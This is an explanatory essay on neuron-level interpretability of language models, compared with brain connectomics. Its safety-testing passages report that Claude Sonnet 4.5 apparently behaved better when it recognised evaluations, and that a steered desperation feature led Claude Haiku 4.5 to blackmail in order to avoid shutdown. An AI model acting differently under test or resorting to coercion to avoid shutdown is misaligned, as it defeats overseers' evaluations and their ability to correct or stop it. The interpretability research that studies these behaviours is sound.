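People would need about 410 person-years to do the naming, more than twelve times what proofreaders spent on the female fly but a tiny fraction of any estimate for the mouse. The 2.4-trillion-weight model has about 130 million neurons, and people would need about 32,500 person-years to name them, a third of Wellcome's estimate for proofreading a mouse brain. So if people had to do the naming, the forecast from connectomics would be roughly right for the largest open models. With the cheapest AI labels, naming the same 130 million neurons would cost about $110,000.

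Whether the automatic labels are good enough depends on how many are wrong. A person could estimate that share to within a few percentage points by checking a random sample of 500, which would take about 250 hours. Correcting the labels would take much longer. If 10% of Qwen3-32B's labels were wrong and somebody had already identified them, fixing them at half an hour each would take 41 person-years. Similarly, in connectomics, software traces the neurons and people spend years correcting its mistakes.

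Some mistakes come from looking only at what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An existing automated label, based on the neuron's inputs, does not mention John. But they found that the neuron contributes the name "John" to the model's output in both cases, so its function is fairly simple even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. They also mention that labels written from different sets of text can disagree about the same neuron.

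A judge can test whether a unit has a single meaning, without using a label, by trying to pick out the one passage that doesn't belong among several that activate the unit. *DUNE* uses this test along with scores for written explanations. In this test, a good unit can't fail because of a badly worded label, but the result still depends on a language model's judgement about which passages belong together.

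### Cammarata's 90%

Cammarata published a case for studying neurons directly, without a dictionary, on 15 October 2026. The method is to look at a neuron's strongest activations in context, trace the neurons that drive it and those that use its output, follow how it grew during training, and have AI agents run experiments on many neurons at once. One neuron in a leading language model seemed to fire on an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali showed that these were also "pr" words.

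The estimate that about 90% have one main job applies to neuron poles, not whole neurons. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two quantities, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counts these two directions, or poles, separately. A neuron with one main job at each pole has two jobs. If the two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Qwen3-32B has almost 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that Cammarata does not yet understand amount to between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

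This 90% is hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023 because the old figure counts neurons whose labels predicted their activity well enough, while the new one counts poles that seem to have one main function. A neuron with a single, subtle function could fail the old test because GPT-4 described it poorly, and a neuron could pass the new test with a label that predicts only its strongest activations. The models also differ, so the 70% that Hindustan Times gives for GPT-2 XL is a more useful comparison. Sampling error from using 500 neurons would shift that figure by only about four points either way, so the change in criterion matters far more than the sample size.

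Cammarata uses a neuron for the Titanic to show how much the thresholds matter. The neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as separate jobs depends on how weak an activation one includes. Some of its activity seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. After inspecting strong activations more closely, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, though from small samples. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) also uses a generous threshold. It finds that a substantial fraction of specialised neurons have a single meaning, but it counts a neuron as having one if just over half of the neuron's activity, by its own measure, comes from one cluster of inputs.

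Neel Nanda objects to this looseness. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, and says that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites two critics who go further. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

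Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right. A label for every neuron would be something like a dictionary of a language, and a person can own a dictionary without being able to read a novel. Nanda's objection is harder to answer, because a flexible enough reader can find a common theme in almost any list of examples. A V shape does link cats to cars, but someone who had seen only the cats and the cars might have settled on any of several other links. Researchers can guard against this by testing whether the theme predicts examples that nobody used to find it. The pool table and the bullet train are such examples, provided Cammarata found them after thinking of the V.

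### The technical paper and its critics

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire did this kind of testing more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of those groups.

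They first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range, which supports Cammarata's habit of concentrating on strong activations. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the upstream neurons that caused them and the downstream neurons that used them. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest. They report that some neurons were polysemantic by any standard.

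AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a separate model used these descriptions in several tests. In one, it distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the passages it picks could be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100, and that the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly pick 495 of the others, so only 16% of its picks would be right.

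In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. In the neuron's strong range, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be hard to do with descriptions that merely sounded plausible. These results are the best evidence so far that a short label can capture most of what matters about a neuron, though about a quarter of the effect is still missing from it.

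The results above all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, someone reading one label a second would take about 79 hours to read the labels for a single token in the largest model.

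inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%, once the count includes an expert that is always switched on. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai has yet to run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. A direct test of the 90% figure is planned but not finished.

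The figure of seventy-nine hours per token overstates the problem, because someone with a particular question can ignore most of the neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. The search found thousands of groups, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer, so the list of parts is short. On the rest, either the behaviour involves more neurons or the search missed the right group.

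Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, partly support Cammarata. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still mean one thing in a recipe and another in a legal contract, but its meaning in any one place is usually clear. They also found that facts spread across many neurons tend to involve neurons for related concepts, so a person can still interpret them.

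Individual neurons already have some practical value, and using them requires no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered the model about as well as trained methods.

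### Building clearer networks, or asking for a description

A developer could also train a network to have parts that are easier to separate. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss, and a person could follow them connection by connection.

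Such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability. Multiplying the $14 million estimate for Qwen3-32B by that factor gives $1.4 billion to $14 billion, about what people expect to pay for a mouse connectome. The team also had trouble keeping larger models interpretable. For now, small models of this kind are most useful for letting researchers see what a complete circuit looks like before they search for one in an ordinary network.

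Another approach doesn't need a parts list. Researchers train a second language model to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. They can produce training examples cheaply because they can get the right answers from the text the first model was processing when they recorded the activations. Once trained, a second model with 32 billion weights needs about 6 × 10¹² operations to write a description of 100 tokens. On a chip that runs at a tenth of its full speed and costs $3 an hour, that description costs about a two-hundredth of a cent.

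However, the reader is itself a network that nobody has fully explained, and it can write a fluent description that has little to do with the activations. It may infer what a model was probably doing from the subject of the text, which would not require looking inside the model. The training examples only partly guard against this, because researchers know what the first model read but usually not what it computed. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

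## What it costs to test an explanation when any intervention is allowed

A label or a circuit is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, and a single test on an artificial network costs almost nothing. The sweep that raised and lowered every neuron's activation in Qwen3-8B cost about $40 in compute. But many behaviours depend on several neurons at once, and the number of possible groups grows far faster than the number of neurons.

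### From single neurons to groups

Testing neurons one at a time can miss important ones. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only those tests would conclude that neither matters. Jonas and Kording could remove any one of 1,565 transistors from their simulated chip without stopping a game, but nobody would expect the chip to work with all 1,565 removed at once.

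Language models add a complication called self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for a removed part. This prevents researchers from getting clean information out of interventions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction, lists self-repair among the reasons reverse-engineering a whole model still looks far off.

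The obvious remedy is to test groups. Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons make about 98 billion pairs. A reply of 160 tokens takes about 2.6 thousandths of a second on one fast chip at full speed, which gives these costs for one reply per group:

| Groups tested | Replies | One chip at full speed | Cost at a tenth of full speed and $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron alone | 442,368 | 19 minutes | $9 |
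| Every pair | 98 billion | 8 years | $2.1 million |
| Every triple | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 million years | $310 billion |
| Every group of ten | 8 × 10⁴⁹ | 6 × 10³⁹ years | $2 × 10⁴⁵ |

A large company could afford to test the pairs for a behaviour it cared about if a program could score the replies. If another model had to judge each reply at a tenth of a cent, that would add $98 million. Pushing each neuron in both directions would quadruple the cost for pairs, and a second prompt would double it again. Free access is still a large advantage here, given how many worms Haspel and colleagues would need to test the pairs among just 302 neurons.

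Testing every triple of neurons would cost $310 billion, as much as 31 mouse connectomes at $10 billion each. Cheaper computing would barely increase the size of the groups we could test, because each extra neuron in a group multiplies the number of groups by roughly 100,000. If computing became a million times cheaper, testing every triple would cost $310,000, but testing every group of four would still cost $34 billion. There are about 10¹³³¹⁶⁶ groups of all sizes.

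### Searching for a circuit

Nobody looks for circuits by trying every group of neurons, so the important question is whether a cleverer method can always find them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this question for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of artificial neurons arranged in layers. The MLP layers of language models are built the same way, so the results also bear on searches among a language model's neurons.

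Adolfi and colleagues call a group of neurons a sufficient circuit if it still produces the network's original output on a given input when all the other neurons are removed. They prove that finding a sufficient circuit with at most a given number u of neurons, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the network. But for every known method that solves all cases, the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, this is true of every possible method.

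Finding a circuit that must work on every possible input is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit means confirming that it doesn't fail on any of them, and the problem of finding one belongs to a higher complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ.

The problem remains hard even for shallow networks or small circuits, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the researcher chooses. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so someone who has found one cannot in general learn how many others exist.

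| Problem | For one input or a few known ones | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small group that suffices alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small group whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small group that, given its activations from another input, produces that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small group that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
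| Find neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Easy | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron it cannot lose | Easy | Open |

A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and "easy" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is an easy problem, and it is close to what automated labelling does. This may partly explain why naming neurons now takes so little effort, while finding out how they work together still takes a lot.

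The last problem in the table is easy because the circuit can include any number of useless neurons. A researcher can solve it by listing the neurons in some order and removing the first half. If the output stays the same, the researcher removes half of the rest as well, and if it changes, puts half of the removed ones back. Repeating this step finds a point in the list where the output is intact but removing the next neuron changes it. For Qwen3-8B's neurons this takes about 19 runs.

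Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of an automatic method that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. The method runs fast, so it probably isn't solving the hard problem. It is well suited to finding circuits with some breaking points and some spare neurons, which can look like the smallest circuit in many tests. This would explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

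*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, rejects as folklore the belief that free access provides a shortcut. It proves that basic searches for circuits are infeasible, even when approximate answers are allowed and researchers can observe and disturb every part of the network.

But these are worst-case results, so the hard cases could include networks that somebody designed to defeat the search. Training on ordinary text may produce networks whose circuits are much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but wrote in 2025 that the evidence was against it.

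The evidence has since become more mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. The small neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that the model has helpful structure. But neither result shows that the circuits are the smallest possible or that they hold on every prompt.

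Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from SAT solvers for the one-input problems. These programs check whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Researchers can translate any NP-complete problem into this form, and SAT solvers often solve it quickly, despite having the same bad worst case. For a model with billions of weights, however, the list of conditions would be enormous, and researchers can't use the same translation to find a circuit that works on every input.

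### Four neurons, two explanations

A search can also find too many explanations that pass the test. Suppose a small network takes two switches as input, each 0 or 1, and should turn on a light when exactly one switch is on. It has four neurons, and the light comes on when their weighted total is more than ½.

| Neuron | Activation (0 if the result is negative) | Weight to the light |
|---|---|---|
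| 1 | first switch − second switch | 1 |
| 2 | second switch − first switch | 1 |
| 3 | first switch + second switch | 1 |
| 4 | first switch + second switch − 1 | −2 |

The four neurons form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and the switches have four settings, so 64 runs cover every possible removal on every input. Six of the groups control the light correctly at all four settings. Two of the six stop doing so if any of their neurons are removed, and these two groups have no neurons in common.

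Neurons 1 and 2 suggest that the network checks for "first but not second" and for "second but not first". Neurons 3 and 4 suggest that it counts the switches that are on and cancels the total if there are two. The second circuit can also be read as "either switch, but not both", which describes it as well as the arithmetic does. Even with perfect data and every experiment run, the researcher has no grounds in the results for preferring one account.

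Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on logic functions, which were small enough for the team to list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not help, because several algorithms fitted and one algorithm could fit in different places.

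One answer is that the network with the light performs the task twice, and a correct explanation should include both methods. That works for four neurons, but in a large model with much overlap, a list of all the working circuits could be longer than the file of weights, which would defeat the purpose of explaining the model.

The choice between the two accounts matters because they give different predictions when someone sets both switches halfway. Both are correct for the four original settings. At the halfway setting, neurons 1 and 2 are silent, so the account based on them predicts that the light stays off. But neuron 3 has an activation of 1, and the light comes on.

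### When an intervention points to the wrong part

The same network shows how removing a neuron can mislead. Removing neuron 1, 2 or 3 alone has no effect on the four original inputs, but removing neuron 4 makes the light come on when both switches are on. This happens because neuron 4 cancels a mistake that neuron 3 would otherwise cause. If neuron 3 is removed as well, the light works again, because neurons 1 and 2 can do the task by themselves. A researcher who had only removed neurons one at a time would naturally conclude, wrongly, that neuron 4 is the essential part.

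The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, calls such errors localization illusions. When silencing or stimulating some neurons changes a behaviour in a specific way, neuroscientists usually infer that those neurons are responsible for that behaviour. The essay cites evidence from machine learning that this inference can fail. Editing weights outside the part of a network that the intervention identified can also change the network's output in a specific way.

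Steering can also mislead by activating a neuron that the network doesn't normally use for the behavior being tested. For example, one neuron might be at 1 for French text and 0 for English, but have no effect on later parts of the network. A second neuron might be at 0 for both languages, even though raising it would make the model switch to French. A researcher who suspects that the network stores the language along the direction halfway between the two neurons might copy the value along that direction from a French text into an English one. This sets both neurons to 0.5, and the model switches to French. The result seems to support the researcher's hypothesis, but the switch came entirely from raising the second neuron. Recording that neuron on ordinary text would reveal the problem, but the researcher might not think to check.

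The difficulty also comes up in safety tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, the rate had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model recognising the test and choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

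The subtraction may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, which is the more obvious explanation, or it could have caused some of the misbehaviour directly. Google DeepMind's team calls distinguishing these explanations a core difficulty in such work. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help to show whether any disturbance has the same effect, and each run takes almost no time. Thinking of the other possible causes and designing a comparison for each takes longer.

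Explanations can also fail when the inputs change, even if the researcher's interventions were sound. A common way to simplify a network is to keep only the few patterns of activity that vary most. Suppose a network's output is a + 10b, and in all the test data a varies widely while b stays at zero. A summary that keeps only a predicts the output perfectly on that data, but is wrong by 10 on an input where b is 1. As The Transmitter notes, such summaries can describe a model well on its training data and fail on data of a different kind. Adolfi and colleagues relate such failures to the gap between finding a circuit that works on known inputs and finding one that works on all inputs.

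More tests give only limited protection against a wrong explanation. A million replies from Qwen3-8B cost about $21. If an explanation makes no mistakes on a million randomly chosen prompts, its error rate on prompts of that kind is very probably below three in a million. For a model that answers 100 million prompts a day, the explanation could still be wrong almost 300 times a day. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts of a different kind, such as those from someone trying to make the model misbehave.

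### Estimating effects from gradients and weights

Exact access has a further advantage, because it lets researchers estimate the results of many interventions without running them. The gradient measures how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. A chip can calculate it for every neuron at once by working through the network forwards and then backwards, which takes about as much computing as three ordinary runs. The effect of removing a neuron is then roughly

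change in output ≈ −(activation) × (gradient for that neuron)

For Qwen3-8B, gradients can estimate the effects of 442,368 separate removals with the computation of three runs, a reduction by a factor of about 147,000. The method for tracing circuits among neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* is based on gradients of this kind.

A similar calculation estimates how one neuron interacts with all the others, using about as much compute as six runs. Repeating it for every neuron takes the equivalent of 2.7 million runs, compared with 98 billion to test each pair of neurons directly.

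These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and removing a neuron is often a large one. In the network with the light, when only the first switch is on, neurons 1 and 3 each contribute 1, for a total of 2. The threshold is ½, so slightly changing either or both neurons leaves the light on, and the gradient is zero for both. But removing both turns the light off. Gradients are a good way to choose which interventions to run, but researchers still have to run them to find out their effects.

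The weights can also help researchers choose. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Similar text activated them most strongly, and both raised the probability of words related to green. But suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

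The features' connections to later features explained why their effects differed. The feature that had no effect in the first intervention connected mainly to features for the number codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue. They could not have learned the feature's role from its label or the first intervention.

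The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so guessing would average 0.5.

| What Claude Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score | Average tests to reach the right feature, in a group of four |
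|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Text that most activates it | 0.457 | 2.4 |
| The same, and the words it promotes | 0.446 | 2.3 |
| Activating text and later features | 0.381 | 2.1 |
| All of these | 0.355 | 2.1 |

In these ten groups, knowing the connections clearly helped, but it saved less than half a test compared with guessing. The usual labels were a poor guide to what a feature does, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to understand a network from a list of labels. Knowing the connections would save more work if a researcher had thousands of candidates, or if each test required someone to read a long transcript.

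Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally refuses because it recognises the scenario as a test. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Of the features tested, only that one made the model blackmail when strengthened.

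The ranking of connections uses both the weights and records of which features are active together. A brain's wiring diagram provides neither directly, so this shortcut depends on access that neuroscientists lack.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have had all of this access to their own models, and both have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. At the end of November 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of that year. His team had been making the autoencoders copy a model's activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate a copy had to be to be useful.

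The team kept most of its tools but changed how it judges them. It now looks for problems related to the safety of future AI systems and chooses a task on current models where success or failure is clear, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything they can confirm with such a task.

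On these tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The correction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 impressed Nanda because it needed only one pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model.

Cost was part of DeepMind's reasoning, though computing cost was not the main complaint. The team judged that sparse autoencoders were not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It also saw no sign that building the most capable models to be interpretable from the start would become affordable. Its broader reasons were disappointing progress, the growing complexity of models that use tools and work through long tasks, and a wish for results within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. Wiblin,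 who interviewed Nanda, likewise summarises Nanda's view as that the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome in time. The team did not rule out that a more ambitious approach could succeed with more time and money.

Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift towards safety work. Anthropic writes that the team's early work mapped models' internal mechanisms, and that the team now increasingly uses its methods to find out why real models behave as they do. One aim is to find problems that are hard to see from the outside, such as a mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and what it is actually doing.

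## Whether one map serves the next brain or model

Explaining one model could be worth a great deal of work if most of the explanation held for the next. Connectomics has a similar problem because every map comes from one animal. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* whether the female fly map describes fruit flies in general or is a "snowflake", a brain unlike any other.

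### Male and female flies

The male fly connectome is fairly clear evidence that a map of one sex's brain covers most cell types in the other's. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026) lists 8,069 brain cell types that look the same in both sexes, 138 that occur in both but differ in form, 289 that occur only in the male, and 71 only in the female. About 95% of the male's types therefore have an unchanged counterpart in the female.

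Male and female fly brains differ somewhat more in their wiring than in their cells. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are unique to males or different in form, but 12% show wiring differences. The figures for the female are under 3% and 4%.

One map can serve the whole species because flies inherit the same plan for building a brain. About 120 stem cells on each side produce most of the central brain. Each has its own pattern of active genes and makes its neurons in a fixed order. The result is so regular that when Schlegel and colleagues counted the 32,388 neurons that lie entirely within the female's central brain, the left and right sides differed by only 27.

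Males and females start from the same plan, and the University of Oxford's *New research reveals how development and sex shape the brain* (2026) attributes the differences to which neurons survive. For example, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* that one family of neurons has 349 members in the male and 205 in the female, but 199 and 201 when sex-specific neurons are excluded.

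The first attempt to reuse a fly map was much less successful. Schlegel and colleagues searched the whole brain of one female for 5,235 cell types that an earlier team had proposed from half of another female's brain. They found 56% easily and another 13% after merging or splitting types, but could not reliably find the remaining 32%. Nearly every neuron had a counterpart of similar shape. The mismatches arose mostly because the earlier team had separated similar cells into types using distinctions that did not hold in a second animal. Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed that each cell in a type should resemble cells in another brain more than it resembles any other cell in its own brain.

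That seems to have worked. When Berg and colleagues added the male map, they revised the types of about 4% of the female map's neurons, whereas the earlier comparison led to changes in over 44% of types. The first percentage is of neurons and the second is of types, but the drop is too large for that difference alone to explain.

Connections carry over from one brain to another less well than types do. Only 53% of the connections between types in the half-brain map also appeared in the whole-brain map. Even the two sides of the same brain shared only about 60%. Most of the missing connections were weak, and connections of more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. These stronger connections make up 16% of all connections but contain 79% of synapses.

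Some of the disagreement between maps comes from how they were made rather than from differences between the flies. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, compared the circuit that tracks heading across four flies, and also compared different versions of the map for the same fly. Changing only the software that detects synapses altered the map of one fly's wiring by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies.

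They then trained simulated networks on each fly's wiring to remember a heading. The networks were off by at most 1.6 degrees on their own wiring, but by 82 to 92 degrees on another fly's, where guessing would give 90. This gap overstates the problem for reuse, because almost any change would have disrupted the networks. Changing every weight by just 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Still, a fly's parts list clearly transfers better than a simulation tuned to one fly.

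Reuse also did little to reduce the work of tracing, as the male map needed slightly more proofreading per neuron than the female map. A public map does save biologists from having to map their own animals. For example, a laboratory that studies smell can look up the relevant neurons in it.

### Mammals may share less

Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors* describes a study in which even genetically identical worms differed in as much as 40% of their connections. The strong connections were consistent across worms, as they are in flies.

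Mammals seem to vary more. *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* describes the nerve cells that control a small ear muscle in mice. Each cell branched in its own way, and matching cells on the left and right of one animal differed as much as cells from different animals. The left and right cells had the same genes and presumably the same environment, so neither seems to have determined the branching.

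Those cells are outside the cortex, and the evidence on individual differences within the cortex is coarser. *Individual variability in functional connectivity architecture of the mouse brain* reports that each mouse has a recognisable pattern in how activity in its cortical regions rises and falls together. Each region contains many neurons, and activity is only indirect evidence of wiring. But if cortical wiring varies this much, a $10 billion mouse map would give biologists a list of cell types and some rules for how they connect, while many of its individual connections would exist in only one mouse.

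### Two dictionaries for one model

Since every copy of a model is identical, different groups' findings about it can be combined without correcting for differences between copies. But the findings are useful only while people still care about that model. Alibaba described Qwen3 in 2025, and by late 2026 the family had reached Qwen3.8.

Knowing how well two maps of the same model agree helps in judging how much carries over to a new model. A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so researchers can make a second map by training it again from different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same model and the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its direction in one autoencoder was within about 45 degrees of its counterpart's in the other. That is a close match in a space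 with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are almost always near 90 degrees apart.

Later studies use the same angle but different rules for how often a feature has to reappear, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Model | Dictionaries | Features that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 2 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 2 | 42% |
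| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 96 | 52%, in at least 95% of the others |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 3 | 64%, 56% or 3%, in both of the others |

The three figures in the last row come from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), which allowed 64, 128 or 256 features to be active at once. Changing this one setting can therefore make a model's features look mostly reproducible or hardly reproducible. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find rare concepts by using a larger dictionary. Many of the features that did not reappear had good labels, so a convincing label does not show that another dictionary would contain the same feature.

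The disagreement matters less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that only about 10% of features almost never reappeared. Deleting these did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, though each dictionary divided that region along different directions.

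When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many labels still scored well. Whether features reappear is therefore a better test than label scores of whether a dictionary reflects what a network has learned.

*Position* (2025) argues that careful choices of design and training can make dictionaries highly consistent. The GPT-2 results partly support this. In an older type of sparse autoencoder, 81% of the features were stable, but the autoencoder captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the type in the table. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling features from many dictionaries and keeping those that recurred, much as the fly researchers now define cell types by comparing brains. The drawback is that this requires training several dictionaries.

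Circuits are harder to carry over than lists of features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes translating diagrams of how features influence one another from one dictionary to another. Matching features one to one preserved 22% of a diagram, with stronger connections counting for more. Letting each feature correspond to a combination of up to 32 others raised this to 57%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because the dictionaries use different features to represent the same things, but over 40% of the diagram is still lost in translation, even though both dictionaries describe the same model.

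This makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. If two dictionaries for the same model share 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between dictionaries for two different models does not show that the models differ. Labeling neurons instead of dictionary features avoids this problem within one model, but neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another model trained from scratch.

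### From one model to its successor

A map should carry over most easily when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it a little further for some purpose. The new version starts with the old weights, so its neurons keep their places and researchers can test the old labels directly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on four different tasks and using Google's published dictionaries for the original to see which features changed. An old dictionary is convenient for this because it stays fixed while the model changes, but it has no entry for a concept that the model first learned during fine-tuning.

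For models with different designs, researchers can use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. It gives each feature a direction in both models. If a feature's direction in one model has almost zero length, the feature belongs only to the other model.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one. It found 18,940 shared features and 910 that belonged only to the mixture-of-experts model. This suggests about 95% overlap, leaving out features found only in the ordinary model, but the paper warns that the method overestimates sharing when two models' activations differ a lot. The features also did not fall into the clear groups that usually appear when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, so the count depends on the cutoff chosen for calling a feature shared.

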